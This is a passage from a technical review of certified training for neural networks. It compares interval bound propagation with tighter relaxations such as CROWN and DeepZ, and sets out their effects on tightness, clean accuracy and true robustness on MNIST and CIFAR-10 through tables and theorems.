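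*Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) shows how badly the slack can compound in networks that read a sequence item by item and update an internal state at each step. In one example, each step rotates a two-number state by 45 degrees, shrinks it by about 15% and adds a small disturbance of size up to ε. The length of the true state never exceeds about 4.7ε. But the rotation mixes signs, so the IBP box grows by more than 20% per step, and after 20 steps its radius is 93ε. In other designs, including the language-model architecture Mamba, each part of the state is only multiplied by non-negative numbers, so no signs clash and the repetition itself adds no slack.

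### Random weights start out loose

Before training, a network's weights are random, and about half the routes between an input and an output are positive. The sum of d₁ random signed terms grows like the square root of d₁, but the sum of their absolute values grows like d₁ itself. For two layers with normally distributed weights and d₁ hidden neurons, Mao and colleagues derive

τ = √π · Γ((d₁ + 1)/2) / (d₁ · Γ(d₁/2)) ≈ √(π / 2d₁)

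where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions, and τ is the ratio of the two average radii. With two hidden neurons τ is 0.79. With 500, the width of the next-to-last layer in CNN7, the field's standard seven-layer convolutional network, it is about 0.056.

Tightness at initialization also falls exponentially with depth. In a linear network with L layers and at least d neurons in each hidden layer, it is at most the two-layer value for width d, raised to the power L/2 (rounded down). A six-layer network of width 500 therefore starts with a tightness below 0.0002. Rescaling the initial weights doesn't help, because it changes both boxes by the same factor.

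Because of this insensitivity to scale, a low IBP loss does not imply high tightness. A network can lower its IBP loss by making its boxes smaller without making them more accurate. Certified training commonly starts from weights chosen to keep the IBP boxes the same size from layer to layer. Mao and colleagues found that, with these starting weights, extra depth slightly improved the initial IBP loss even though tightness fell sharply.

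ReLU networks need a local version of the measure because a ReLU that is off blocks every route through it. Mao and colleagues fix the on-off pattern at a given input and compute the ratio using only the routes that remain open. If the small network has ReLUs on h₁ and h₂, both are on at x₁ = 0.5, x₂ = 0.2, and τ is 0.5. At x₁ = 0.2, x₂ = 0.5, h₂ is negative, so only the routes through h₁ remain and τ is 1. In a random two-layer network, switching off half the neurons raises τ by a factor of about 1.41.

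The local measure is strictly valid only for balls so small that no ReLU switches on or off, but it stays accurate for larger ones. Mao and colleagues compared it on a small MNIST network with the exact value, which they computed using a slow optimisation method. The average error was at most 0.5% for ε up to 0.05 and 2.2% at ε = 0.1.

### Why training on the bound raises tightness

Let U(ε) be the average IBP loss at radius ε, so that U(0) is the ordinary loss on unmodified pictures. The difference U(ε) − U(0) is what IBP training adds to ordinary training. Mao and colleagues prove, for linear networks under certain assumptions, that

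∇[U(ε) − U(0)] · ∇τ ≤ 0

where both gradients are with respect to the weights. A small training step moves against the first gradient, so the part of the step that comes from IBP can't lower tightness.

The assumptions are demanding. No input value may exceed 1 in size. Every pair of an input and an output must have the same tightness, and must keep it in common as the weights change slightly. And the exact box has to respond much less to the weights than the IBP box does. If w* is an entry of the exact matrix and w† the matching entry of the IBP matrix, the requirement is

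‖∇w*‖ / w* ≤ c · ‖∇w†‖ / w†

for a constant c that depends on M, the largest row sum of the exact matrix. A value of c up to 1/(1 + 4M) is always small enough, which means 0.2 for M = 1 and about 0.024 for M = 10.

A two-layer network with a separate weight for every connection can never meet this last requirement. Changing one weight changes w* and w† by the same magnitude, and w* is never larger than w†, so the relative change in w* is never smaller. The theorem can therefore apply only to deeper networks or to networks that share weights. The Lean proof shows that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but not that trained networks satisfy them, so the evidence for the mechanism comes mainly from measurement.

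Mao and colleagues trained a three-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 at many radii between 0.00001 and 0.05. With IBP training, tightness rose with the radius until it reached 0.98, where the interval bounds are almost exact. Tightness rose in the same way with SABR, which applies IBP only to a small box inside the perturbation ball. Adversarial training with PGD barely changed tightness at any radius. The theorem therefore gives the right direction in practice, even when its conditions are far from met.

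High tightness lowered clean accuracy at every radius. It also lowered certified accuracy at radii up to about 0.005 (a little over 1/255), but raised it at radii from 0.01 (about 2.5/255).

### Tightness and accuracy across training methods

Mao and colleagues also compared five training methods on one four-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10: PGD, SABR, IBP, COLT and IBP-R. COLT trains with a tighter relaxation instead of intervals, and IBP-R is adversarial training with a mild penalty based on IBP bounds.

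| Method | Tightness, ε = 2/255 | Clean | Certified | Tightness, ε = 8/255 | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.001 | 81.2% | – | 0.007 | 69.3% | – |
| COLT | 0.009 | 78.4% | 60.7% | 0.057 | 51.7% | 26.7% |
| IBP-R | 0.033 | 78.2% | 62.0% | 0.124 | 51.4% | 27.9% |
| SABR | 0.182 | 75.6% | 57.7% | 0.950 | 48.2% | 31.2% |
| IBP | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% | 0.977 | 42.2% | 31.0% |

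At both radii, clean accuracy falls with every increase in tightness, but the effect on certified accuracy depends on the radius. At 2/255, certified accuracy is highest for IBP-R, whose intervals are about 30 times too wide, and more than ten points lower for the IBP network, whose intervals are nearly exact. At 8/255, the two networks with tight intervals have the highest certified accuracy, by three points or more.

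The comparison is imperfect because the accuracies for COLT and IBP-R come from earlier publications and the methods differ in more than tightness. SABR provides a cleaner test because a single parameter, λ, sets the size of its inner box as a fraction of the full ball. SABR is IBP training at λ = 1 and adversarial training at λ = 0. On CNN7 at ε = 2/255, reducing λ from 1 improved both clean and certified accuracy until λ reached 0.4, where tightness dropped below 0.5.

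Removing the IBP regularization entirely also works poorly. In *CTBENCH*, Mao and colleagues found the same kind of curve for SABR and two other methods on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Weakening the regularization at first raised both clean and certified accuracy. Past an optimum, clean accuracy kept rising but certified accuracy fell steeply, perhaps only because the networks became harder to verify.

In these experiments, tightness depends on λε, the size of the box propagated through IBP, and hardly at all on the ε that the network is supposed to withstand. A network can therefore train against a large ball without being fully restricted, as long as training propagates only a small box through IBP.

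### Width and depth

If tightening a bound restricts the network, then a network that starts out looser must be restricted more to become tight. Depth reduces initial tightness much faster than width does, so adding layers should be less worthwhile than widening the existing ones.

Mao and colleagues tested this by training networks of 3 to 13 layers with IBP on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255. For each network, they measured the share of its training images that IBP could certify, because a network with more capacity should fit its training data at least as well as a smaller one. The share peaked at seven layers and then declined. Tightness after training fell quickly up to seven layers and rose again beyond that, which suggests that in the deepest networks the pressure for tight intervals had used up the added capacity.

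By contrast, widening CNN7 from half to sixteen times its standard width raised the certified share of the training set at every step, with diminishing returns, while tightness gradually fell.

Widening a network usually raises certified accuracy on test images slightly. Doubling the width of CNN7 at 2/255 raised it from 60.87% to 62.03% with IBP-R and from 62.84% to 63.28% with SABR. The one exception was IBP at 8/255, where certified accuracy fell from 34.17% to 33.98%. The effect was far larger on a narrow, fully connected MNIST network with six hidden layers, where going from 100 to 400 neurons per layer raised certified accuracy from 67.71% to 79.89%, while tightness fell from 0.871 to 0.803.

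A theorem about compression helps explain why width matters so much. Suppose a linear network compresses images into k numbers and then reconstructs them. If the images vary in only k ways, the network can restore every image perfectly. But when the compression directions are random and the images have many pixels, the IBP radius of a box grows by a factor of about 0.64k and the exact radius by about 0.8√k. For k = 100 these factors are 64 and 8, so even the tightest possible box comes out eight times too large. A hidden layer as wide as the input can pass the box on unchanged. A network therefore needs far more width to preserve boxes than to preserve images.

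### Switching neurons off

A ReLU that stays off throughout the ball outputs zero, so it adds nothing to the IBP radius. It also blocks paths through the network that might have conflicted. Training can therefore tighten the intervals by turning neurons off, and researchers had already observed that IBP training does this. An obvious guess is that better methods do better because they keep more neurons active.

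*CTBENCH* tested this guess by measuring the share of neurons that are active on unmodified test images. After ordinary training, 42.99% are active on MNIST and 35.79% on CIFAR-10, so more than half are off even without any pressure for robustness. The guess was wrong on MNIST at ε = 0.1. MTL-IBP and TAPS, which applies IBP to the early layers and an attack to the rest, switched off more neurons than plain IBP but still had better clean and certified accuracy.

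At ε = 0.3 the order reversed, and these two methods kept more neurons active than IBP. Mao and colleagues suggest that the important factor is a method's ability to keep neurons active when the task requires them. A neuron that is inactive for every image is hard to reactivate, so IBP training may lose some neurons early that would be useful later. This is a hypothesis, and the counts follow no consistent pattern across datasets. The number of inactive neurons is also a poor indicator of how much training has restricted a network.

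### When tightness is worth having

*CTBENCH* repeated the comparison of tightness and certified accuracy with six well-tuned methods. At the smaller radius on each dataset (0.1 for MNIST and 2/255 for CIFAR-10), networks with higher tightness had lower certified accuracy. At the larger radii (0.3 and 8/255), the two had no clear relation, and networks of similar tightness could differ considerably in certified accuracy.

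The results at the smaller CIFAR-10 radius also show the benefit of high tightness. Mao and colleagues checked each network both with IBP alone and with a complete verifier limited to 1,000 seconds per image. The last column gives a lower estimate from random sampling and an upper estimate from IBP of the share of unstable neurons, those that can switch between on and off within the ball.

| Training method | Certified by IBP alone | Certified by complete verifier | Unstable neurons |
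|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 54.22% | 55.99% | 0.97–1.26% |
| CROWN-IBP | 49.92% | 57.11% | 1.16–1.69% |
| TAPS | 28.22% | 61.27% | 1.00–1.68% |
| SABR | 12.12% | 63.61% | 1.37–2.82% |
| STAPS | 0.72% | 64.21% | 1.32–2.64% |
| MTL-IBP | 0.62% | 64.41% | 1.53–3.42% |

CROWN-IBP replaces the last stage of the interval calculation with the tighter linear bounds of CROWN, and STAPS combines SABR with TAPS. The two columns of certified accuracy rank the methods in exactly opposite orders. IBP can prove almost nothing about the best network in the table, yet that network is robust on nearly two thirds of the test images.

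A complete verifier does not need tight intervals because it splits the problem at unstable neurons, and certified training leaves few of them. Even with MTL-IBP, at most 3.42% of neurons are unstable. Having few unstable neurons is a much weaker requirement than having almost no cancellation, which IBP needs. At small radii, training for tighter intervals than the final verifier needs therefore reduces both clean accuracy and provable robustness.

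A tighter bound is worth restricting the network for when IBP itself has to supply the certificate, for example in a system that must check each new input as it arrives and can't spend minutes on it. For such a system, the first network in the table is the best of the six, and the MTL-IBP network is useless.

Large balls are harder to certify because they make more neurons unstable, so the verifier has more to split and depends more on the quality of its bounds. The looser networks in the five-method comparison did worse on large balls, and in *CTBENCH* no method beat plain IBP at 8/255 by more than the variation between random seeds. Some of the restriction seems necessary at that radius with current verifiers, but the last few hundredths of tightness are probably unnecessary. SABR, with a tightness of 0.950, certified as many images as IBP at 0.977 and correctly classified six percentage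 points more of the unmodified images.

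## Why tighter relaxations can train less robust networks

At large perturbation radii, networks trained on tighter relaxations usually have lower certified accuracy than networks trained with IBP. Researchers have found this repeatedly, even though a tighter relaxation seems an obvious remedy if the looseness of IBP forces training to restrict the weights. Jovanović and Balunović call this the paradox of certified training: the relaxations that can be used to prove the most about an ordinary network tend to make worse training targets.

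### How the relaxations enclose a ReLU

The relaxations differ mainly in how they treat an undecided ReLU, one whose input z could be negative or positive. Let l and u be the lower and upper limits on z, for example l = −3 and u = 1.

| Relaxation | Lower limit on output | Upper limit on output | Area enclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP and hBox | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| DeepZ | z/4 | (z + 3)/4 | 3 |
| CROWN | 0 | (z + 3)/4 | 2 |

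DeepZ uses two parallel lines with slope u/(u − l). CROWN has the same upper line, but its lower line is either 0 or z, whichever makes the area between the lines smaller. The lower line is 0 when −l ≥ u, as here.

hBox treats undecided ReLUs as IBP does. But it keeps exact linear expressions for the linear layers and for ReLUs whose sign is settled, so terms can cancel there. A fifth relaxation, CROWN-IBP (R), is the combination of intervals and CROWN bounds from the previous section.

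A smaller area doesn't guarantee a better final bound. In the example, DeepZ allows an output as low as −3/4, which no ReLU can produce and which IBP rules out. Of these four alternatives, only hBox is provably at least as tight as IBP on every network.

### Tight on a fixed network, worse in training

Jovanović and Balunović first trained a three-layer convolutional network on MNIST in the ordinary way. They then measured the percentage of test images that each relaxation could certify at 100 radii between 0 and 0.07. Their tightness score is the area under the resulting curve, so a relaxation that certified every image at every radius would score 7. Next they trained the same architecture with each relaxation and used that relaxation to certify the resulting network at ε = 0.3.

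| Relaxation | Tightness score | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 95.9% | 86.8% | 89.7% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 95.1% | 83.7% | 87.9% |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | 93.4% | 75.4% | 84.5% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 92.5% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 92.6% | 70.2% | 84.3% |

This score compares relaxations on one fixed network, unlike the propagation tightness of the previous section, which compares networks under one fixed relaxation, IBP.

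The CROWN and CROWN-IBP (R) networks are less robust than the IBP network, not just harder to analyse. The IBP network is provably robust on 86.8% of the test images, while attacks show that the CROWN network is robust on at most 84.3% and the CROWN-IBP (R) network on at most 84.5%. For the hBox and DeepZ networks, the upper limits are 87.9% and 87.0%, so either could be as robust as the IBP network.

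The same pattern appeared on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, where IBP reached 29.0% and the tighter relaxations reached between 20.0% and 24.3%, except for CROWN, which ran out of memory. The pattern mostly disappears at small radii. On a fully connected MNIST network at ε = 0.1, training with DeepZ gave 92.5% certified accuracy and IBP gave 89.5%. There are exceptions even at ε = 0.3. When Jovanović and Balunović doubled the learning rate on that network, CROWN-IBP (R) reached 70.3% and IBP reached 61.1%.

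### What a perfect optimiser would do

If one relaxation is at least as tight as another on every network, the highest certified accuracy that any network can reach is at least as high under the tighter one. This is because the tighter relaxation certifies at least as many images on the network where the looser one certifies the most, and it may certify more on some other network. Jovanović and Balunović conclude that, with a perfect optimiser, the choice between two such relaxations would depend only on tightness.

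Training with hBox should then do at least as well as training with IBP, yet it ended three points lower. hBox certifies 86.8% of the images on the network that IBP training produced, so a better network for hBox is known to exist. Gradient descent on the hBox bound instead led to a network with 83.7% certified.

The theorem doesn't cover CROWN or DeepZ against IBP, because neither is tighter on every network.

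### Jumps in the bound

One reason for gradient descent to fail is that some bounds jump when the weights change slightly. Jovanović and Balunović show this with a single input x in [−1, 1], a single adjustable weight w and the output

y = ReLU(x + w) + 1

For w between −1 and 1, the ReLU's input z can be negative or positive, and the true minimum of y is always 1. When w is zero or less, CROWN bounds the ReLU below by 0 and gets this minimum exactly. When w is positive, it uses the line z instead, whose lowest value is w − 1, and the lower bound on y becomes w. As w rises past zero, the bound drops from 1 to almost 0, although the network has barely changed. The bound's slope in w is 0 before the drop and 1 after it, so the gradient does not reflect the drop.

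hBox jumps for a different reason. Let y = ReLU(x + w) − ReLU(x + w), which is always 0. While the ReLUs are undecided, hBox treats the two copies as independent and gives a lower bound of −1 − w. This approaches −2 as w approaches 1. At w = 1 both ReLUs are certain to be on, the two terms cancel, and the bound leaps to 0. IBP never notices the cancellation and stays at −2, so its bound is worse but continuous. DeepZ is continuous too, because its two lines merge into the exact function as a ReLU becomes decided.

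A further experiment separates the effect of jumps from that of tightness. Jovanović and Balunović loosened IBP by widening each interval by a fixed amount before every ReLU. Training on this bound gave 80.0% certified accuracy on MNIST. They then let the widening vary between zero and that amount in a sawtooth pattern, which makes the bound tighter but discontinuous. Certified accuracy rose to 81.8% when the pattern had few jumps. When the sawtooth was a thousand times finer, certified accuracy averaged 57.0% and varied widely between runs. A tighter bound thus helps training as long as it doesn't add too many jumps.

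Removing the jumps from an existing relaxation is difficult because doing so can introduce new ones. For example, keeping CROWN's lower line at 0 stops the switching but creates a new jump where a ReLU becomes certain to be on. Jovanović and Balunović tested a range of such repairs, and none of the resulting relaxations trained better networks than IBP.

### Sensitivity and smoothness

DeepZ has no jumps but still trains poorly. Jovanović and Balunović attribute this to sensitivity, meaning how complicated the bound becomes as a function of the weights. If the first layer's weights move by δ in a fixed direction, the IBP bound changes in straight pieces. In DeepZ and CROWN, the slope u/(u − l) is itself a ratio of two quantities that depend on δ, and later layers combine many such ratios. The final bound is a ratio of polynomials in δ with a degree of up to

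2 · 3ᴮ · Mᴮ⁺¹

where M is the number of neurons per layer and B is two less than the number of linear layers. With five linear layers and M = 400, that is about 1.4 trillion. This is a worst case, and a high degree doesn't by itself make a function rough, but it leaves room for many poor local minima.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Better Understanding of Training Certifiably Robust Models against Adversarial Examples*, measured how much the loss varied along each gradient step as they trained CIFAR-10 networks, with ε growing slowly from 0 to 8/255. Early on, the tighter relaxations had lower losses, as expected: 0.85 for CAP (equivalent to DeepZ) and 1.20 for CROWN-IBP (R), against 1.64 for IBP. But their losses varied much more along each step, and by the time ε reached its target, both were doing worse than IBP.

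The paper's results for a small CIFAR-10 network, given here as certified accuracy, show the radius at which the order reverses. The last column is for a method the paper proposes.

| Radius | IBP | CROWN-IBP (R) | CAP (DeepZ) | Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 44.6% | 49.9% | 51.5% | 50.6% |
| 4/255 | 37.2% | 35.5% | 38.1% | 38.5% |
| 8/255 | 29.1% | 24.6% | 27.0% | 30.3% |
| 16/255 | 21.7% | 15.6% | 17.9% | 22.1% |

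Lee and colleagues suggest that the tighter methods lead early in training to weights that suit a small perturbation ball, and that the rough loss surface then keeps the weights from changing enough as the ball grows.

Lee and colleagues support this with a theorem. A linear relaxation bounds each score by g·x + b, whose maximum over the ball is g·x + b plus ε times the sum of the absolute values of g. The theorem limits how much the loss gradient can change from one training step to the next, and two of the three terms in that limit come from g and its changes. IBP uses constant bounds, so g is zero and both terms vanish. This means the other relaxations can be rougher, not that they must be. The theorem also assumes that b changes smoothly with the weights. Jovanović and Balunović object that this excludes hBox, CROWN and CROWN-IBP (R), where b can jump. The theorem can therefore explain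 the contrast between IBP and DeepZ but not the behaviour of CROWN-IBP (R), one of the two methods that Lee and colleagues found to be rough.

Their own method is better evidence than the theorem. It computes bounds for the hidden layers with IBP, then tightens the final bound by adjusting the slopes of the lower bounding lines with one gradient step in the final pass. This step happens to push many slopes to zero, which makes the loss smoother. The method beat IBP at every radius in the table. Setting all these slopes to zero regardless of tightness also made the loss smooth, but the bound was looser and the network performed worse.

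Mixing bounds also helps at large radii. One version of CROWN-IBP starts with the tight bound and gradually replaces it with the IBP bound. Lee and colleagues compare this version with training on the tight bound throughout. On CIFAR-10, the gradual switch raised certified accuracy from 26.7% to 33.1% at a radius of 8/255, but lowered it from 53.8% to 47.7% at 2/255.

### Smoothing the loss

If roughness is the obstacle, smoothing the loss should let tight relaxations show their advantage. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* tests this by replacing the loss at the weights θ with its average over nearby weights:

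L_σ(θ) = E[ L(θ + noise) ], where the noise is normal with standard deviation σ

Averaging turns each jump in the loss into a slope about as wide as σ and makes local minima shallower. On one small network, a σ of 0.000001 left a bad local minimum in place, 0.00005 removed it, and 0.0005 flattened the loss so much that the useful minimum disappeared too.

The average can't be computed exactly, so the experiments use two estimates. The first, PGPE, compares the loss after adding a random change to the weights with the loss after subtracting that change from the original weights. Repeating this for 128 random changes shows which directions lower the smoothed loss. PGPE doesn't need gradients, so it can also train on bounds without them.

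The table gives certified accuracy for a small three-layer network. A complete verifier checked all the networks, so the verification doesn't depend on the relaxation used in training.

| Setting | IBP, ordinary training | CROWN, ordinary training | IBP, PGPE | CROWN, PGPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.23% | 90.04% | 87.02% | 91.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.23% | 66.69% | 74.00% | 74.28% |
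| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.69% | 36.72% | 34.09% | 38.95% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.72% | 22.97% | 21.75% | 22.19% |

IBP gives the best result in every row under ordinary training, and CROWN does under PGPE. But at the two larger radii, the best result overall still comes from ordinary IBP training, and at 8/255 even CROWN did slightly worse with PGPE. The PGPE runs also started from adversarially trained networks, while the ordinary runs did not, so smoothing is not the only difference between the two halves of the table.

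The second estimate, randomised gradient smoothing (RGS), averages the ordinary gradient at two randomly shifted copies of the weights. It is up to 40 times faster than PGPE, but it cannot detect a jump, because the jump does not affect the gradient on either side of it. In the one-weight example above, with w = 0 and σ = 0.1, the average gradient is +0.5, while the smoothed bound has a slope of about −3.5. RGS nevertheless worked about as well as PGPE on the three-layer MNIST network, and better on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 (41.14% against 38.95%). Either jumps do less damage than roughness, or RGS helps for some other reason.

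RGS is fast enough for a five-layer network. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, it raised certified accuracy with CROWN from 53.16% to 54.91%, compared with 53.81% for MTL-IBP and 45.36% for IBP. Even without smoothing, CROWN beat IBP by almost eight points here. On a wider version of the network, RGS with CROWN reached 59.34% and MTL-IBP reached 56.36%.

At 8/255, RGS with the tight CROWN relaxation still did worse than IBP, at 25.25% against 29.12%. Starting the same training from the IBP network's weights raised the result to 29.25%, which suggests that training from scratch gets stuck even with smoothing. The smoothing work offers another possible explanation, in line with the previous section: at large radii, a network may need IBP's strong restriction to be certifiable at all. It leaves open whether discontinuity, roughness and sensitivity fully explain the paradox.

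The computation required is a serious obstacle. Training the five-layer CIFAR-10 network with CROWN and RGS takes roughly 350 GPU-hours, compared with one for IBP and just over three for MTL-IBP. RGS itself only doubles the training time, and the rest comes from computing CROWN bounds at every step. Doing so remained infeasible for CNN7, which has 17 million weights. Smoothing has not replaced IBP since then. In 2026, Melis and colleagues still described IBP as the core of all recent state-of-the-art methods, and De Palma attributed the success of loose relaxations in training to their smoothness and continuity.

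### An optimisation failure and a misleading measure

Lee and colleagues divide the problem into formulation, which a tighter relaxation improves, and optimisation, which a smoother one improves. The hBox result is entirely a failure of optimisation. The IBP-trained network scores better than the hBox-trained one even under the hBox bound, but training with hBox did not find a network that good. Similarly, CROWN certifies 74.0% of the MNIST images on the DeepZ-trained network, but only 70.2% on the network trained with CROWN itself.

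However, better optimisation might not completely fix CROWN training. The IBP-trained network is provably robust on 86.8% of the images, but CROWN can certify only 46.7%. By CROWN's certified accuracy, this network looks much worse than the CROWN-trained one, even though the CROWN-trained one is robust on at most 84.3%. This is a Goodhart effect of the kind described in the second section, but in accuracies instead of losses. A perfect optimiser of CROWN's certified accuracy would reach at least 74.0%, but its network might still be less robust than the IBP-trained one.

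Goodhart's law also applies to the choice of which relaxation to train on. Jovanović and Balunović computed tightness scores on eight networks with ordinary or adversarial training, and CROWN ranked first, DeepZ second and IBP last on every one. Anyone choosing a training method by these scores would have chosen CROWN. But certified training adapts the weights to the relaxation, so it produces networks unlike those eight. On the IBP-trained network the ranking is almost exactly reversed: IBP and hBox certify 86.8%, CROWN-IBP (R) 64.9%, CROWN 46.7% and DeepZ 12.4%. This is close to the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, in which a proxy stops tracking the goal once optimisation leaves the familiar range. Jovanović and Balunović add that most earlier designers of relaxations had pursued only tightness and had unknowingly made their bounds discontinuous or sensitive.

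## What certified training costs in clean accuracy and in true robustness

On CIFAR-10, certified training lowers a seven-layer network's clean accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points, depending on the method and the radius. How much it reduces true robustness is harder to establish, because verifiers can prove almost nothing about adversarially trained networks, which are the natural comparison. The table gives results from *CTBENCH*, which trained the same architecture, CNN7, with every method. EDAC is a refined form of adversarial training. With ordinary training, CNN7 reaches 91.27% clean accuracy.

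| Training method | Clean, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Attack, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 | Attack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 88.67% | about 0% | 72.41% | 78.71% | about 0% | 35.93% |
| EDAC | 89.18% | about 0% | 72.42% | 78.95% | about 0% | 42.48% |
| IBP | 67.49% | 55.99% | 56.10% | 48.51% | 35.28% | 35.48% |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60% | 57.11% | 57.28% | 48.25% | 32.59% | 32.77% |
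| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 64.41% | 67.69% | 54.28% | 35.41% | 36.02% |

### Clean accuracy

Adversarial training with PGD lowers clean accuracy by 2.6 points at 2/255 and by 12.6 points at 8/255. IBP lowers it by 23.8 and 42.8 points at the same radii. The difference between the two methods is not a reliable measure of how much accuracy is lost by training on the bound, because the PGD network may be less robust than it appears under attack and may have kept some of its accuracy for that reason.

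MTL-IBP is a better comparison for IBP. At 2/255, its clean accuracy is 11.3 points higher than IBP's, and its robustness is also higher, so nearly half of the clean accuracy lost with IBP training at that radius brought no gain in robustness. At 8/255, MTL-IBP's clean accuracy is 5.8 points higher. Its true robust accuracy is proven to be at least 35.41%, and IBP's is at most 35.48%, so MTL-IBP can be at most 0.07 points less robust.

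Two methods from 2026 further reduce the loss of clean accuracy at 2/255 through distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another. Melis and colleagues report 79.21% clean and 65.08% certified accuracy for their own method, and 81.55% and 64.60% for De Palma's. Even De Palma's clean accuracy is almost ten points below that of ordinary training.

The relative loss of clean accuracy is larger on TinyImageNet. At a radius of only 1/255, IBP reduces clean accuracy from 47.96% to 26.77%, while MTL-IBP reduces it to 35.97% and PGD to 46.78%.

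### What the limits prove at the smaller radius

At 2/255, the PGD network has higher accuracy under attack than the MTL-IBP network. This doesn't show that the PGD network is more robust, because both figures are upper bounds on true robust accuracy.

The PGD network's certified accuracy of about zero is weak evidence of fragility because it was measured on only ten images. Even if the verifier could certify one image in five, it would fail on all ten about 11% of the time.

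The PGD network's true figure is probably much closer to 72% than to zero, since adversarial training held up when Uesato and colleagues re-tested it with a new kind of attack. But this estimate relies on attacks, which can't prove it. De Bartolomeis and colleagues use AutoAttack, a strong standard suite of attacks, in their own comparison, though they warn that such attacks may miss a substantial share of a network's errors.

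The MTL-IBP network is more robust than the IBP network, because its certified accuracy exceeds the IBP network's attack accuracy. The two networks' certified and attack accuracies put the lead in true robustness between 8.3 and 11.7 points. Chance is not a plausible explanation for this lead, because the standard deviation of certified accuracy across three random seeds was 0.68 points for IBP and 0.37 for MTL-IBP.

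The ranking reverses when IBP does the certifying, with 54.22% of images certified for the IBP network and 0.62% for the MTL-IBP network. This percentage is a sound lower bound on true robust accuracy, and it is close to the objective of IBP training. Choosing between the networks by this measure would produce a Goodhart effect, because the less robust network scores far higher on it. Each step of this argument rests on a proof or a counterexample.

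The two networks also differ in other training settings, such as the penalty on large weights, so comparing them can't establish that the IBP loss is responsible. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023) came closer to isolating its effect in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, which introduced MTL-IBP. They varied the weight on the IBP loss and tested each network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. As the weight rose, clean accuracy fell steadily, and in most settings IBP alone could certify more images. But in some settings, attack accuracy and certified accuracy under stronger verifiers rose at first and then fell. At 2/255, MTL-IBP best balanced clean and certified accuracy with a weight between 0.1% and 1%. At 8/255, the best weight was about 50%.

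Certified accuracy is a lower limit on true robust accuracy and attack accuracy is an upper limit, so they also give firmer evidence on whether tighter relaxations produce more robust networks. At 2/255, the CROWN-IBP network's certified accuracy of 57.11% exceeds the IBP network's attack accuracy of 56.10%, so training with the tighter bound produced the more robust network. The same holds on TinyImageNet, where the two figures are 22.14% and 19.84%. At 8/255, the IBP network's certified accuracy of 35.28% exceeds the CROWN-IBP network's attack accuracy of 32.77%, so the IBP network is more robust.

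### Larger radii

At 8/255 the ranges for IBP, MTL-IBP and the two adversarially trained networks all overlap, so these results can't rank them. Still, the PGD network can be at most 0.65 points more robust than the IBP network, and the EDAC network at most 7.2 points more robust.

A result from outside the table shows that networks can be more robust at this radius than IBP training made them. SortNet, an architecture designed to resist small changes to each pixel, has a certified accuracy of 40.39%, according to the comparison by Melis and colleagues, which is more than four points above the attack accuracy of the PGD, IBP and MTL-IBP networks. Because SortNet's architecture is different, the result can't show whether the IBP bound limited the other networks' robustness. At 2/255, SortNet's certified accuracy is only 56.94%.

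At still larger radii, IBP training can produce a more robust network than adversarial training does. In *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024) trained CNN7 on CIFAR-10 with a long schedule and averaged five runs. They trained the PGD networks on a ten-step attack, and the certified figures come from IBP alone.

| Radius | IBP, certified | IBP, attack | PGD, attack |
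|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 29.02% | 29.43% | 40.14% |
| 16/255 | 21.62% | 21.72% | 21.13% |
| 24/255 | 16.56% | 16.73% | 15.14% |

At 24/255, the IBP networks' certified accuracy is higher than the PGD networks' accuracy under attack. At 16/255 the IBP average is also higher, but the difference is smaller than the uncertainty in either average. At 8/255 the PGD networks may be much more robust, although their accuracy under attack is again only an upper limit on their true robustness. That accuracy is also four points higher than the PGD result in *CTBENCH* for the same architecture and radius, so the training schedule can matter as much as the difference between many methods.

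Adversarial training also has a Goodhart problem, which is easiest to see when it uses a single-step attack. Networks trained this way can learn to resist that attack while losing nearly all resistance to stronger ones, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. At 24/255, training on one such attack gave an average accuracy of 0.23% under AutoAttack. Adding an IBP term to the loss raised this to 14.79%. The IBP loss is never below the worst-case loss, so it can't become small while the network remains vulnerable.

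IBP's advantage did not carry over to CIFAR-100, where accuracy under attack at 24/255 was 3.78% for IBP and 6.15% for PGD. Even on CIFAR-10, IBP's accuracy under attack at this radius was only 16.73%, so the IBP networks did better only where every method did badly.

### A case where robustness is exactly measurable

De Bartolomeis and colleagues measured the true robustness of adversarially trained networks by using a simpler set of perturbations. They replaced the ball with a few perpendicular lines through the input and allowed a change of up to ε along any one of them. Searching along each line gives the exact robust accuracy. They compared adversarial training with certified training that uses the DeepZ relaxation.

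On CIFAR-10, certified training did worse by up to 15 points in clean accuracy and up to 5 in true robust accuracy. The differences reached 25 and 45 points on an artificial task with two classes of points in ten dimensions, placed on two concentric spheres whose surfaces are 20 apart. The perturbations were at most 5 long, less than half the gap, so a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, and a conflict between accuracy and robustness can't explain the shortfall.

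The shortfall grew with the number of lines. With ordinary Euclidean balls, the shortfall measured by attacks grew as the radius increased and as the gap between the spheres narrowed. De Bartolomeis and colleagues attribute this to unstable neurons, which are more common in these conditions and have the loosest relaxation. The experiment used small networks and a method that is no longer competitive, so the size of the effect may not carry over to MTL-IBP. It still establishes that certified training can reduce true robustness compared with adversarial training, which the CIFAR-10 results for full balls do not settle.

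### Whether accuracy and robustness conflict anyway

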